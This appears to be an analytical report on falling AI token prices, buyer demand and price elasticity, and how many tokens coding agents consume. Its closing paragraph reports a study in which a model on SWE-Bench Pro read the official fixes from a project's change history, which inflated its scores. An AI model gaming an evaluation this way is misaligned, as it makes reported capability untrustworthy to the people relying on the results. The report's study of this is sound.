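*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) attributes −0.9% of the fall in AI costs to hardware and 103.7% to a residual that covers better model designs and software. The negative share would mean that hardware had made AI slightly more expensive.

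Du doesn't show where this figure comes from, and other evidence points the other way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023, which compounds to about 3.3 times as much over three years. Using 49% in the calculation above lowers the algorithmic factor on the science questions only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.1. Epoch AI also found that Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 P100 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

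Du's claim is more plausible for the early years. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Many of the steepest price cuts came before that doubling, so better chips can't have contributed much to them.

Ordinary measures of computing speed may understate how much newer chips help with running AI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Some gains depend on both hardware and software. Storing a model in 4 bits is a software decision, but getting the full benefit requires a chip that can calculate in 4 bits, so there is no single correct way to divide these gains between the two.

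#### The price war of 2024

The studies agree more closely on competition. Du tested the price series for breaks and found the strongest one in May 2024. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. Gundlach and colleagues saw an irregular drop around the same time and thought cheap open models might have forced the makers of closed models to respond.

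However, a rival's low price doesn't prove that the incumbent had a high margin. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek released its own, R1, at $0.55. Du argues that o1's price must have reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. But Du also explains that DeepSeek's design uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computing about eighteenfold. DeepSeek may therefore have had much lower costs, and o1's price doesn't show what the model cost OpenAI to run.

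### What the newest models cost

Customers who always buy one of the best models have seen a very different price history. This table gives list prices per million tokens from GPT-4 onwards, with some cheap models for comparison.

| Date | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $30.00 | $60.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | $10.00 | $30.00 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | $5.00 | $15.00 |
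| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | $75.00 | $150.00 |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | $15.00 | $75.00 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | $1.75 | $14.00 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | $5.00 | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| June 2026 | MiMo-V2.5 Flash (Xiaomi) | $0.10 | $0.30 |
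| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Late 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI), shorter prompts | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The early OpenAI prices come from Du and Epoch AI, whose combined prices imply the output figures for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The Opus 4.1 price comes from *Anthropic’s Claude Haiku 4.5 matches May’s frontier model at fraction of cost*, an October 2025 news story. When Fable 5 came out, Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, compared it with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and those two models' prices follow from that comparison. The MiMo price comes from a table reproduced in *Anthropic brings Mythos to the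 masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The prices of OpenAI's main models fell sharply until the end of 2025 and then rose. The input price of GPT-6.2 Astra is more than four times that of GPT-5.2, released about a year earlier. In May 2026, the investor Tunguz (2026) noted the same reversal and wrote that Google's prices were tripling each year.

Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models from $15 to $5 and then to $4, but it also introduced a more expensive line above them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) called Fable 5 the company's most expensive release yet, at double the price of Opus, but Opus 4.1 had cost 50% more than Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the restricted Claude Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Fable 5. Anthropic told Axios that a more capable model gives customers a "lower overall cost per task". That may be true for difficult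 work that a cheaper model would get wrong several times, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the claim.

Du found almost no trend in flagship prices. Using 12 prices from March 2024 to January 2026, Du estimates that flagship prices halve every 3.6 years, but the trend explains only about 3% of the variation. Prices for the cheapest group of models Du studied halved every 1.1 years.

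This result is partly due to how Du defined the groups. A "flagship" is any model with an input price above $5, so a leading model that becomes cheap stops being a flagship. GPT-5.2, at $1.75, would count as mid-range. Du also lists GPT-4 as a flagship but later uses it as the starting point for the mid-range trend. Because each group contains models of similar price rather than similar ability, even the fastest-falling group shows only a 1.9-fold yearly decline. The lack of a downward trend among top models is probably real, since the table above shows no steady decline either, but Du's method would tend to produce that result anyway.

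Prices of cheap models have also changed less than one might expect. Du records an input price of $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. GPT-6 Luna had the same input price in late 2026. Open-weight models are in a similar range. On OpenRouter in March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models averaged $0.24 and Meta's averaged $0.13. Some models sell for as little as $0.01, but for nearly two years large companies have repeatedly priced small models at about $0.10 while improving them.

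Most of the fall in the price of a given level of ability reaches customers when sellers release a better model at about the same price as an earlier one. Sellers rarely cut the price of a closed model after releasing it, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data. The average price buyers pay therefore depends heavily on how often they switch models, and on whether they switch to a cheaper model or a better one.

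### How much of a price cut reaches the bill

A model line's list price can be a poor guide to the cost of getting work done. The input price of Haiku, Anthropic's line of smallest models, quadrupled from $0.25 for Claude 3 Haiku to $1 for Haiku 4.5, with Haiku 3.5 in between at $0.80 (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*). But according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, the new model coded about as well as Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier, at a third of the cost.

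The next change was a price cut. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, a million tokens cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output if the prompt is no longer than 100,000 tokens, a tenth of Haiku 4.5's prices. Longer prompts cost $0.50 and $2.50, half of Haiku 4.5's prices. A prompt of 99,000 tokens therefore costs about one cent, and a prompt of 101,000 tokens about five.

Agents can easily cross that line because they reread a growing record at every step. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and its record grows by 10,000 tokens each time, so that the last request contains 200,000. In total it reads 2.1 million tokens. On Haiku 4.5 that would cost $2.10 before any discount for cached text. On Haiku 5.5 the first ten steps cost about 6 cents and the last ten about 78 cents, for a total of $0.83. The customer saves 60%, not the 90% that the headline price suggests. (The example leaves out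 output tokens, whose number may change as well, because Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with adjustable effort.)

Cuts to cached-input prices can mislead in the same way. In *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Axios expected the 75% cut to Fable 5.1's cached-input price in September 2026 to make long-running agents cheaper. With Fable 5.2, Anthropic cut the cached-input price again, from $0.25 to $0.20 per million tokens, and reduced input and output prices by a fifth.

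How much this saves depends on the mix of tokens. Take an agent whose tokens are 90% cached input, 6% fresh input and 4% output, close to the coding agent described earlier. A million tokens of that mix would cost:

| Model | Cached input | Fresh input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $0.90 | $0.60 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| Fable 5.1 | $0.23 | $0.60 | $2.00 | $2.83 |
| Fable 5.2 | $0.18 | $0.48 | $1.60 | $2.26 |

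The 75% cut lowers the bill by 19%, because most of the money goes on output. For an agent that rereads much more and writes much less, with 98% cached input and 0.5% output, the same cut would save 53%. Both figures assume the agent uses the same number of tokens on each model, and they ignore the charge for storing text in the cache. The first assumption is doubtful, because Fable 5.1 wrote much more than Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's tests.

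### Why the best score keeps getting more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of testing AI models had stayed flat or risen, even though a given score became five to ten times cheaper to reach each year. The average cost of running the software-engineering test barely changed, but for some models it reached thousands of dollars. The cost of running the science questions rose. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

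Frontier models have become more expensive to run because developers spent the savings on bigger models and longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much computing, so the better answer costs ten times as much as the old one did. They estimate that the cost of frontier models rises three- to eighteenfold a year. The exact rate is uncertain because the estimate relies on only five to seven record-holding models per test, but costs rose on all three tests.

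The researchers also estimated that about half of the progress in scores on the science questions came from spending more. Among the best-value models, scores rose by 1.30 a year in log-odds, but by only 0.68 when the cost of the test was held constant. Starting from 50%, a score would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. Extra spending explained much less of the progress on mathematics and software engineering. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, improved those skills without directly making the models more expensive to run.

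The philosopher Toby Ord, by contrast, argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, a claim Epoch AI set out to answer. If he is right, each advance brings a higher running cost. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but someone has to pay for each long answer.

Epoch AI accepts much of this but disputes how long the burden lasts. It gives the example of an AI that can build a copy of a complex piece of software for $50,000 when the ability first appears. If prices fall tenfold each year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold each year, the slower end of Epoch AI's range, it would still cost $2,000 after two years. The example applies to a customer who wants only that software, but one who responds to lower prices by ordering something more ambitious each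 year may keep paying $50,000.

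## What market data show about how buyers respond

When AI prices fall, customers can spend less, use more or choose a better model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer and colleagues, provides the fullest public evidence on which of these they do. Using sales records from 2023 to 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that buyers mostly chose better models. They also tried to measure the price elasticity of demand directly, but their estimate was too close to one to show whether lower prices raise spending.

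### Where the records come from

Most of the data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI models. The researchers collected each model's prices and token counts from the OpenRouter website and archived copies of it. For open-weight models, the site also breaks down token counts by provider, the company whose machines run the model. The second source is Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, whose records show what each business customer used each day between July 2023 and June 2025.

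Neither source covers people who use ChatGPT or Claude through a subscription, or companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at young companies. In late 2025 programming made up nearly half of their tokens and role-play about 15%, a mix that isn't typical of the economy as a whole. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the market for running language models. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established, but in those years they were choosing almost entirely among OpenAI's models.

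Azure is also much bigger than OpenRouter, processing 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025 alone, about as many as OpenRouter processed in the whole year. The main results on prices and elasticity still come from OpenRouter data, because the researchers could compare many sellers only there.

### Better models at a steady price

Demirer and colleagues calculated the average price buyers paid by weighting each model's price by the number of tokens it handled. The average for input stayed close to $1 per million tokens throughout 2025. The average for output moved between about $2 and $4 per million, with no clear trend.

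Over the same months, the models in use got much better. The researchers scored them with an Artificial Analysis index built from eight tests, on which GPT-4 had scored 0.24. The median score, weighted by the number of tokens each model processed, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year. At the pace of price decline described in the last section, a buyer content with January's level of ability could have been paying perhaps 10 to 20 cents per million input tokens by December, while the average buyer was still paying a dollar.

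When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet arrived at nearly the same price as 3.7 and displaced it in much the same way, although many customers stayed with the older model. Customers who switched got a better model for about the same price, which keeps the average price flat.

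Trading up is a central theme of the 2026 version of the study, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. A passage quoted by asator, in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, compares AI with personal computers and smartphones, whose prices fell modestly while their abilities grew enormously. The comparison is good, but the OpenRouter data are totals, so they can't show whether individual customers upgraded. New customers with harder work would also have raised the median score. The average price also leaves out discounts for cached input, which OpenRouter didn't report at the time, so the true price was below $1 and may have been falling.

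Buyers traded up, but mostly not to the best models. In December 2025 the best model available scored above 0.7 on the index, but 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Average scores ranged from 0.32 for models used in translation to 0.51 for those used in programming. Prices varied even more. Buyers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher in search results), $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The low legal price is surprising if buyers pay extra wherever mistakes are expensive.

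### The discount on open models

Buyers also passed up the apparent saving from open models, which cost roughly 90% less than closed ones. For models with equal test scores, age and features, the estimated discount is 87%, so a customer paying $1,000 a month for a closed model could in principle have had the same measured ability for about $130.

Most buyers didn't choose the cheaper open models. According to the study's summary, open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%, but its own weekly figures rise from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then return to 25% by December. Tunguz (2025), drawing on a report by OpenRouter, gives a steadier share of 22 to 25%, with a brief peak of 35%. By all of these figures, closed models kept most of the usage despite costing several times as much. Closed models may be better in ways the tests miss, and buyers may also have worried about privacy,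 support or an unfamiliar brand. The usage data can't show whether buyers were responding to real differences or to prejudice.

Habit may also matter, because a firm that never tries a cheaper model won't respond to its price. On Azure, about half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model.

In 2026 OpenRouter's customers changed course. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese open models went from a small fraction of use in March to more than half by summer, and that the platform's revenue per token fell by about 60%. In the week ending November 22, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The steady average price of 2025 did not survive this. Between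 early January and mid-November 2026, the average price of paid tokens fell by 83%, as EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports. (That average divides spending by tokens, so unlike the 2025 series it should reflect discounts for cached text.)

One reason is that buyers were getting less for the extra money. In summer 2026, Tunguz (2026) estimated that the most expensive group of models cost 13 times as much as the cheapest group and had about 20% more measured ability.

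Other businesses were slower to switch to low-cost models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, used open or Chinese models. Many were instead setting defaults that steered employees from the most expensive American models to mid-priced ones, such as OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. YipitData, a market research firm, likewise found that OpenRouter's customers moved to low-cost models much faster than other groups did. OpenRouter's data may therefore be a good guide to how price-conscious developers behave but not to how banks or insurers do.

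### The elasticity estimate

Buyers switch to better or cheaper models, which shows that they care about quality and price, but it doesn't show the elasticity, or how much their use changes when prices change. Elasticity is hard to measure because better models cost more and also attract more use, so a simple comparison of prices and token counts would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

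BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs* summarizes OpenRouter's own report as finding that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. BestHub treats this as the effect of a price cut. That can be a large error, because the figure comes from comparing different models, and the cheaper ones are often cheaper because they are worse.

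Demirer and colleagues got around the problem by comparing companies that sell the same model. More than 20 providers offer some of the open-weight models, often at quite different prices. The researchers had 32,539 observations, each recording how many tokens one provider processed with one model on one day. They fitted an equation of this form:

log(tokens) = β × log(price) + speed, delay and prompt-length terms + fixed effects

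The coefficient β is the elasticity, with a minus sign because use falls as price rises. A fixed effect gives each member of a group its own baseline, so the estimate depends only on departures from that baseline. The three versions of the equation differ in which fixed effects they include.

| Baselines | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Each date | −0.55 | 0.09 |
| Each date and each model | −1.08 | 0.19 |
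| Each model on each date, and each provider of each model | −1.11 | 0.22 |

A baseline for each date removes the effect of OpenRouter's overall growth. The estimate still compares models of different quality, so −0.55 probably understates how strongly buyers respond to price. Adding a baseline for each model removes lasting differences in quality and doubles the estimate. This estimate still has a problem, because a provider that is always cheap may also be unusually reliable or well known, and customers might choose it for that reason.

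The last version deals with this by giving each provider its own baseline for each model. It also gives each model a new baseline every day, which accounts for anything that affects all of the model's sellers at once, such as good publicity or the release of a rival model. This version therefore measures how much more a provider sells when it lowers its price relative to its own usual level and to others selling the same model that day.

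The estimated price elasticity of −1.11 is too uncertain to count as even weak support for the Jevons paradox. The standard error is 0.22, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to −1.54. A tenfold price cut would reduce spending by about half at −0.68 and raise it to about three and a half times its original level at −1.54.

The comparison also doesn't measure how the whole market responds to a price cut, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose ten providers each process 100 million tokens a day with the same model. One cuts its price by 10% and gains 11 million tokens a day, all from the other nine. The equation would give an elasticity of about 1.1, although total use has not changed. When all ten cut the price by the same amount, customers have no new reason to switch providers, so the market-wide response should be smaller.

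Some of the switching is automatic. Unless developers name a provider, OpenRouter's software picks one for each request, partly on price, so a provider that cuts its price receives more traffic even if no customer decides to switch. This adds to the measured elasticity, but it only moves requests from one provider to another.

The estimate of 1.1 is surprisingly small, since the providers sell the same model through the same connection and buyers can easily switch. Errors in the price data may partly explain this, because they tend to push such estimates towards zero. For instance, the equation uses only the price of fresh input, so it doesn't account for a provider's lower prices on output or cached text. The true response between providers could therefore be stronger than 1.1, but that still wouldn't show how much the whole market expands when prices fall.

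Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results count against a Jevons effect in the short run. They leave the long run open, because firms may take time to decide whether and how to use AI, and studying day-to-day price changes can't capture that delay. The journal version, which has three of the four authors and uses only the OpenRouter data, expands on the point about delay, and its abstract doesn't list an elasticity among the findings. According to a passage reproduced by asator in *KI ist anders*, factories took a generation to rearrange their floors around electric motors, even after electricity had become affordable. A hospital that wants AI to help with diagnosis has to redesign its procedures, retrain staff and get regulatory approval, so it can't respond to a price cut within a week.

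### How fast total use has grown

A strong long-run response should show up in total use, which has grown very quickly. OpenRouter processed 6.4 trillion tokens a week in early January 2026 and 93.4 trillion in the week to August 23, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026). The weekly total that Yicai Global reported for late November, 210 trillion, was about 33 times the January level.

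Google's growth has been slower, from a far larger base. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that customers were processing 7 billion tokens a minute through the company's API. Tunguz noted that the figure passed 10 billion in the next quarter. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that it was nearly 32 billion a year after Pichai's remark, up 40% in three months. That is about 4.6 times Pichai's figure, and comes to some 320 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter therefore now handles roughly two-thirds as many tokens as Google's API, although some of OpenRouter's requests go to Google's models and appear in both totals.

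Google's total across all its products is larger still, at 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026. *Speed, cost, accessibility key in next phase of AI race* reports that figure and puts API use at 19 billion tokens a minute, or about a quarter of the total. Much of the rest came from products such as the AI summaries in Google Search, which users don't pay for and often haven't asked for.

*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) argues that token volumes are rising about as fast as token prices are falling, so cheaper tokens alone won't increase revenue. It cites a 330-fold rise in Google's tokens over two years. The conclusion may be right, but Google's total includes so many free tokens that it is weak evidence of how paying customers respond.

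There are fewer comparable figures for Microsoft. Besides the 100 trillion tokens for one quarter of 2025, Tunguz reports that Microsoft had more than 250 customers on course to use over 1 trillion tokens each in a year. Together, those customers would use at least 250 trillion tokens in that year.

### A long-run elasticity, and why not to trust it

It is tempting to divide this growth by the fall in prices and call the result an elasticity. OpenRouter's paid tokens make the calculation easy, because EconoTimes gives both halves: use rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold between the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026. The average price at the end was therefore 7.6/44, or 17%, of its starting level. With the constant-elasticity formula from earlier,

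elasticity = log(44) / log(44/7.6) ≈ 2.2

Two other sources give similar results. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450%, or 5.5-fold. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, found that token use among a group of Ramp's customers grew 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold. Tunguz puts the fall in price at 43%, but these growth figures imply 58%, which this report uses.

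| Buyers | Tokens | Spending | Average price | Naive elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, paid use | 44× | 7.6× | −83% | 2.2 |
| Bain's estimate | 5.5× | 2.8× | −50% | 2.5 |
| Ramp customers | 11.1× | 4.7× | −58% | 2.8 |

All three are well above one, which is consistent with Jevons but doesn't prove him right, because the average price can fall without any seller changing a price. Suppose a marketplace has one customer, who buys 100 million tokens a month at $1 per million. A second customer arrives and buys 900 million a month from a cheaper model at $0.10 per million. Use rises tenfold, the average price falls by 81%, and total monthly spending rises from $100 to $190. The formula gives an elasticity of 1.4, although neither customer has responded to a price change.

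OpenRouter's total tokens grew about 33-fold during 2026, while use of Google's API roughly tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Buyers in general had access to the same falling prices, so the difference suggests that OpenRouter was gaining customers, or large new kinds of work, much faster than the market as a whole.

Agents create the same illusion within a single customer's account. Because so much of an agent's input is cached, a developer who replaces a chatbot with an agent will use far more tokens at a lower average price. The change in how the developer works has lowered the average price, but the formula treats the lower price as the cause of the change.

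Improvements in models also make it hard to isolate the effect of price. Bain's analysts attributed the growth they found to companies upgrading, agents using more tokens per request and staff attempting harder tasks once they believed AI could do them. Much of that growth might have happened at constant prices. On OpenRouter in 2025, use grew quickly while the average price hardly changed, so the elasticity formula would have produced an enormous value or an undefined one.

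OpenRouter calculates its own elasticity measure, which EconoTimes reports as 5.5 for the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 for the third and 1.2 for the fourth up to November 16. Customers' willingness to use more AI at lower prices is very unlikely to have fallen that fast. More likely, use in the spring was growing for other reasons while the average price moved little, which made the measure large because it divides by the change in price.

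Spending levelled off in the latest four-week comparison, even though paid use rose 39%. Because prices fell, flat spending implies an elasticity of about one. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, took the figures as a sign that elasticity was falling towards zero, but at zero, use would have stayed the same and spending would have dropped by more than a quarter. Some weakening of demand is still plausible. In June, Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics* (2026) had suggested that a shift to cheaper models might explain a fall in an index of spending on AI tokens.

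### What happened after large price cuts

Price cuts on unchanged models would give the clearest evidence of how buyers respond, but they are rare. Closed models accounted for most of the tokens on OpenRouter, but their prices changed in only 0.9% of weekly observations, weighted by use. Most well-known price cuts, such as the 67% cut for Claude Opus 4.5, came with the release of a new model.

OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 came close to an experiment on how buyers respond to lower prices. Three weeks after launching its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI cut the price of the smallest, Luna, by about 80% and that of the mid-sized Terra by 20%, effective July 30 (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Luna's price fell to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The price of the largest model, Sol, didn't change, so Sol could serve as a comparison. Luna's use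 had to grow about fivefold for spending on it to hold steady.

Luna became popular, ranking third on OpenRouter in mid-August and sixth a week later, when several new models arrived, according to DoNews. But a rank doesn't show how much use grew, and a three-week-old model would have been gaining users even without the price cut. Even full sales figures would need careful interpretation, because OpenAI says it also reduced the credits subscribers spend on each use of Luna and Terra, while keeping subscription prices and quotas the same. Subscribers could therefore use many more tokens without paying extra.

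The release of very cheap models offers a rougher test of how buyers respond. Demirer and colleagues tracked use of the leading models for 20 days before and after several releases. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not especially capable, seemed to add to total use without taking much from its rivals. The pattern was clearer for xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which gained a huge share of the market within a week in August 2025 while Claude 4 Sonnet continued to grow, apparently unaffected. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study that the Demirer study replaced, had already found that some releases attract new use while others mainly displace existing models.

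So low prices seem to bring in work that people would not otherwise have given to AI. It is less clear how much they would pay for that work, since Grok Code Fast 1 was free in Roo Code, a popular coding app, and xAI had arranged partnerships with several others. Usage also surged when OpenRouter offered Ox Alpha, an anonymous model, free for a limited time in August 2026. The model processed 11.6 trillion tokens in three days, about an eighth of OpenRouter's total for the week.

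## How many tokens AI agents use

Agents account for part of the growth in token use. They can use more than a thousand times as many tokens on a coding task as a chatbot uses in a conversation about code. Most of those tokens are earlier text that the model processes again.

### How a session adds up

A language model retains no information between requests, so an agent's software has to resend the whole record of the job at every step.

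Suppose an agent starts with a record of 20,000 tokens and takes 50 steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and its tools return 1,500. The first request contains 20,000 tokens, the second 22,000 and the last 118,000. With n steps, a starting record of S tokens and a tokens added per step,

input tokens = n × S + a × n(n − 1)/2

This comes to 1 million plus 2.45 million, or 3.45 million input tokens, compared with 25,000 output tokens. On average, the model reads each token in the record about 29 times. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a session of 100 steps needs 11.9 million input tokens, 3.4 times as many. (The formula assumes that the software never shortens the record. Some agents summarize older parts of it, which slows the growth but can lose details.)

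This is what the 50-step session would cost at three sets of prices:

| Prices | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023 | $103.50 | $1.50 | $105.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, no caching | $27.60 | $1.00 | $28.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, with caching | $1.85 | $1.00 | $2.85 |

The GPT-4 figure is hypothetical, because that model couldn't hold so much text. With caching, the customer pays once to store each of the 118,000 tokens, then pays Anthropic's cached rate of $0.20 per million each time the model rereads them. Storage costs $1.18, assuming a price of $10 per million tokens, and rereading costs $0.67. The assumed storage price is 1.25 times the input price, the same ratio as on Anthropic's rate card for the 5.1 models.

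By comparison, a chat exchange with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 2.8 cents on Fable 5.2 and would have cost 6 cents on GPT-4. Someone who has gone from chatting with GPT-4 to running agents on Fable 5.2 pays less per token but about 47 times as much per job.

How much caching saves depends on the seller's price for cached input. Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had list prices of $10 for input and $50 for output, but cached input cost $0.25 on Fable 5.1 and $1 on Astra, according to OpenAI's price list. The session would have cost $3.56 on Fable 5.1 and $6.06 on Astra, 70% more.

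The savings also depend on timing. If a developer using Anthropic's five-minute cache pauses for longer than that near the end of the session, the next request has to store the whole record again. That costs over a dollar, while rereading the same text from the cache would have cost about two cents.

### What researchers have measured

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models work on 500 real software problems, four times each, using the same agent software. On average, a task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single question that required reasoning about code. The paper's abstract rounds this to 1,000. Smith (2026) repeated that figure in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, written for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, whose director co-wrote the paper by Bai, Huang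 and colleagues.

These ratios compare different jobs. After a chat about a bug, the programmer still has to fix it, whereas the agent attempts the whole repair. The gap in cost is also smaller than the gap in tokens, because most of an agent's tokens are cheap cached ones. The 50-step session uses about 2,300 times as many tokens as the chat exchange but costs about 100 times as much.

The consultancy Gartner estimates, rather than measures, a much smaller difference, with agents using 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. That may be reasonable for agents that look something up and stop, but the 50-step session has used more than 30 times as many tokens as the chat exchange by its third step.

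Bai and colleagues found that cached reads were the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every phase of the work, from planning to final checks. In the 50-step session, cached reads are the smallest cost because Fable 5.2's cached rate is a fortieth of its input price. If that rate were a tenth, as GPT-5's was when Bai and colleagues did their tests, cached reads would cost $2.67, more than storage and output combined.

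The widely repeated claim that one run of a task can use 30 times as many tokens as another comes from the same study and describes the extreme case. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a problem used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Someone running a single large job can't rely on the average to set a budget, as a company running thousands of tasks can.

It's also hard to predict which tasks will use many tokens. Among problems that software engineers expected to fix in under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues let the models inspect the code and estimate how many tokens they would need, the correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. For two of the older Claude models, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing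 the task.

### What makes some runs so expensive

When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, they found that agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files far more often in the more expensive runs. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The difficulty of the problem can't explain this pattern, because each comparison is between runs of the same problem. The agents in the more expensive runs were probably repeating work without making progress.

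Agents also tend to keep working on problems they can't solve, and the customer pays for these attempts even though they produce nothing usable. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens per problem, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million.

Tool output is expensive because it stays in the record. If a command in step 10 of the 50-step session returns a log of 20,000 tokens, the model processes that log in each of the next 40 requests. This adds 800,000 input tokens, which cost $6.40 without caching or about 36 cents with it. If the command returned the same log in step 49, it would add only 20,000 tokens.

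Vague instructions lengthen sessions too. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* compares detailed task descriptions with plain prose versions of the same tasks. With the plain versions, agents took 16.4% more turns and spent 29.7% more on tokens. The formula gives a similar figure: 16.4% more steps would raise the input of the 50-step session by 30%. The match is partly luck, because the real sessions had different lengths, but it shows how a modest increase in steps can raise token use by a larger percentage.

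AI agents can use more tokens checking work than doing it. *Agent coding costs hide in review not generation* summarizes a study of 30 software tasks in which automated code review used 59.4% of the tokens and writing the code used 8.6%.

#### Reasoning effort

Users can also choose to spend more by raising the effort setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of doing so on tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort could not have produced more successes. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, the average cost for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The model reasoned more within each step and took almost twice as many steps, so it reread a longer record more often. In the most extreme case across all models and tests, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

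Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money, apparently because an agent that doesn't plan can need more requests. On one set of tasks, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 requests with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

Agents usually solve more tasks at higher effort, but part of the improvement on SWE-Bench Pro came from finding the answers. The project files included a history of later changes, some of which contained the official fix. Sol read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

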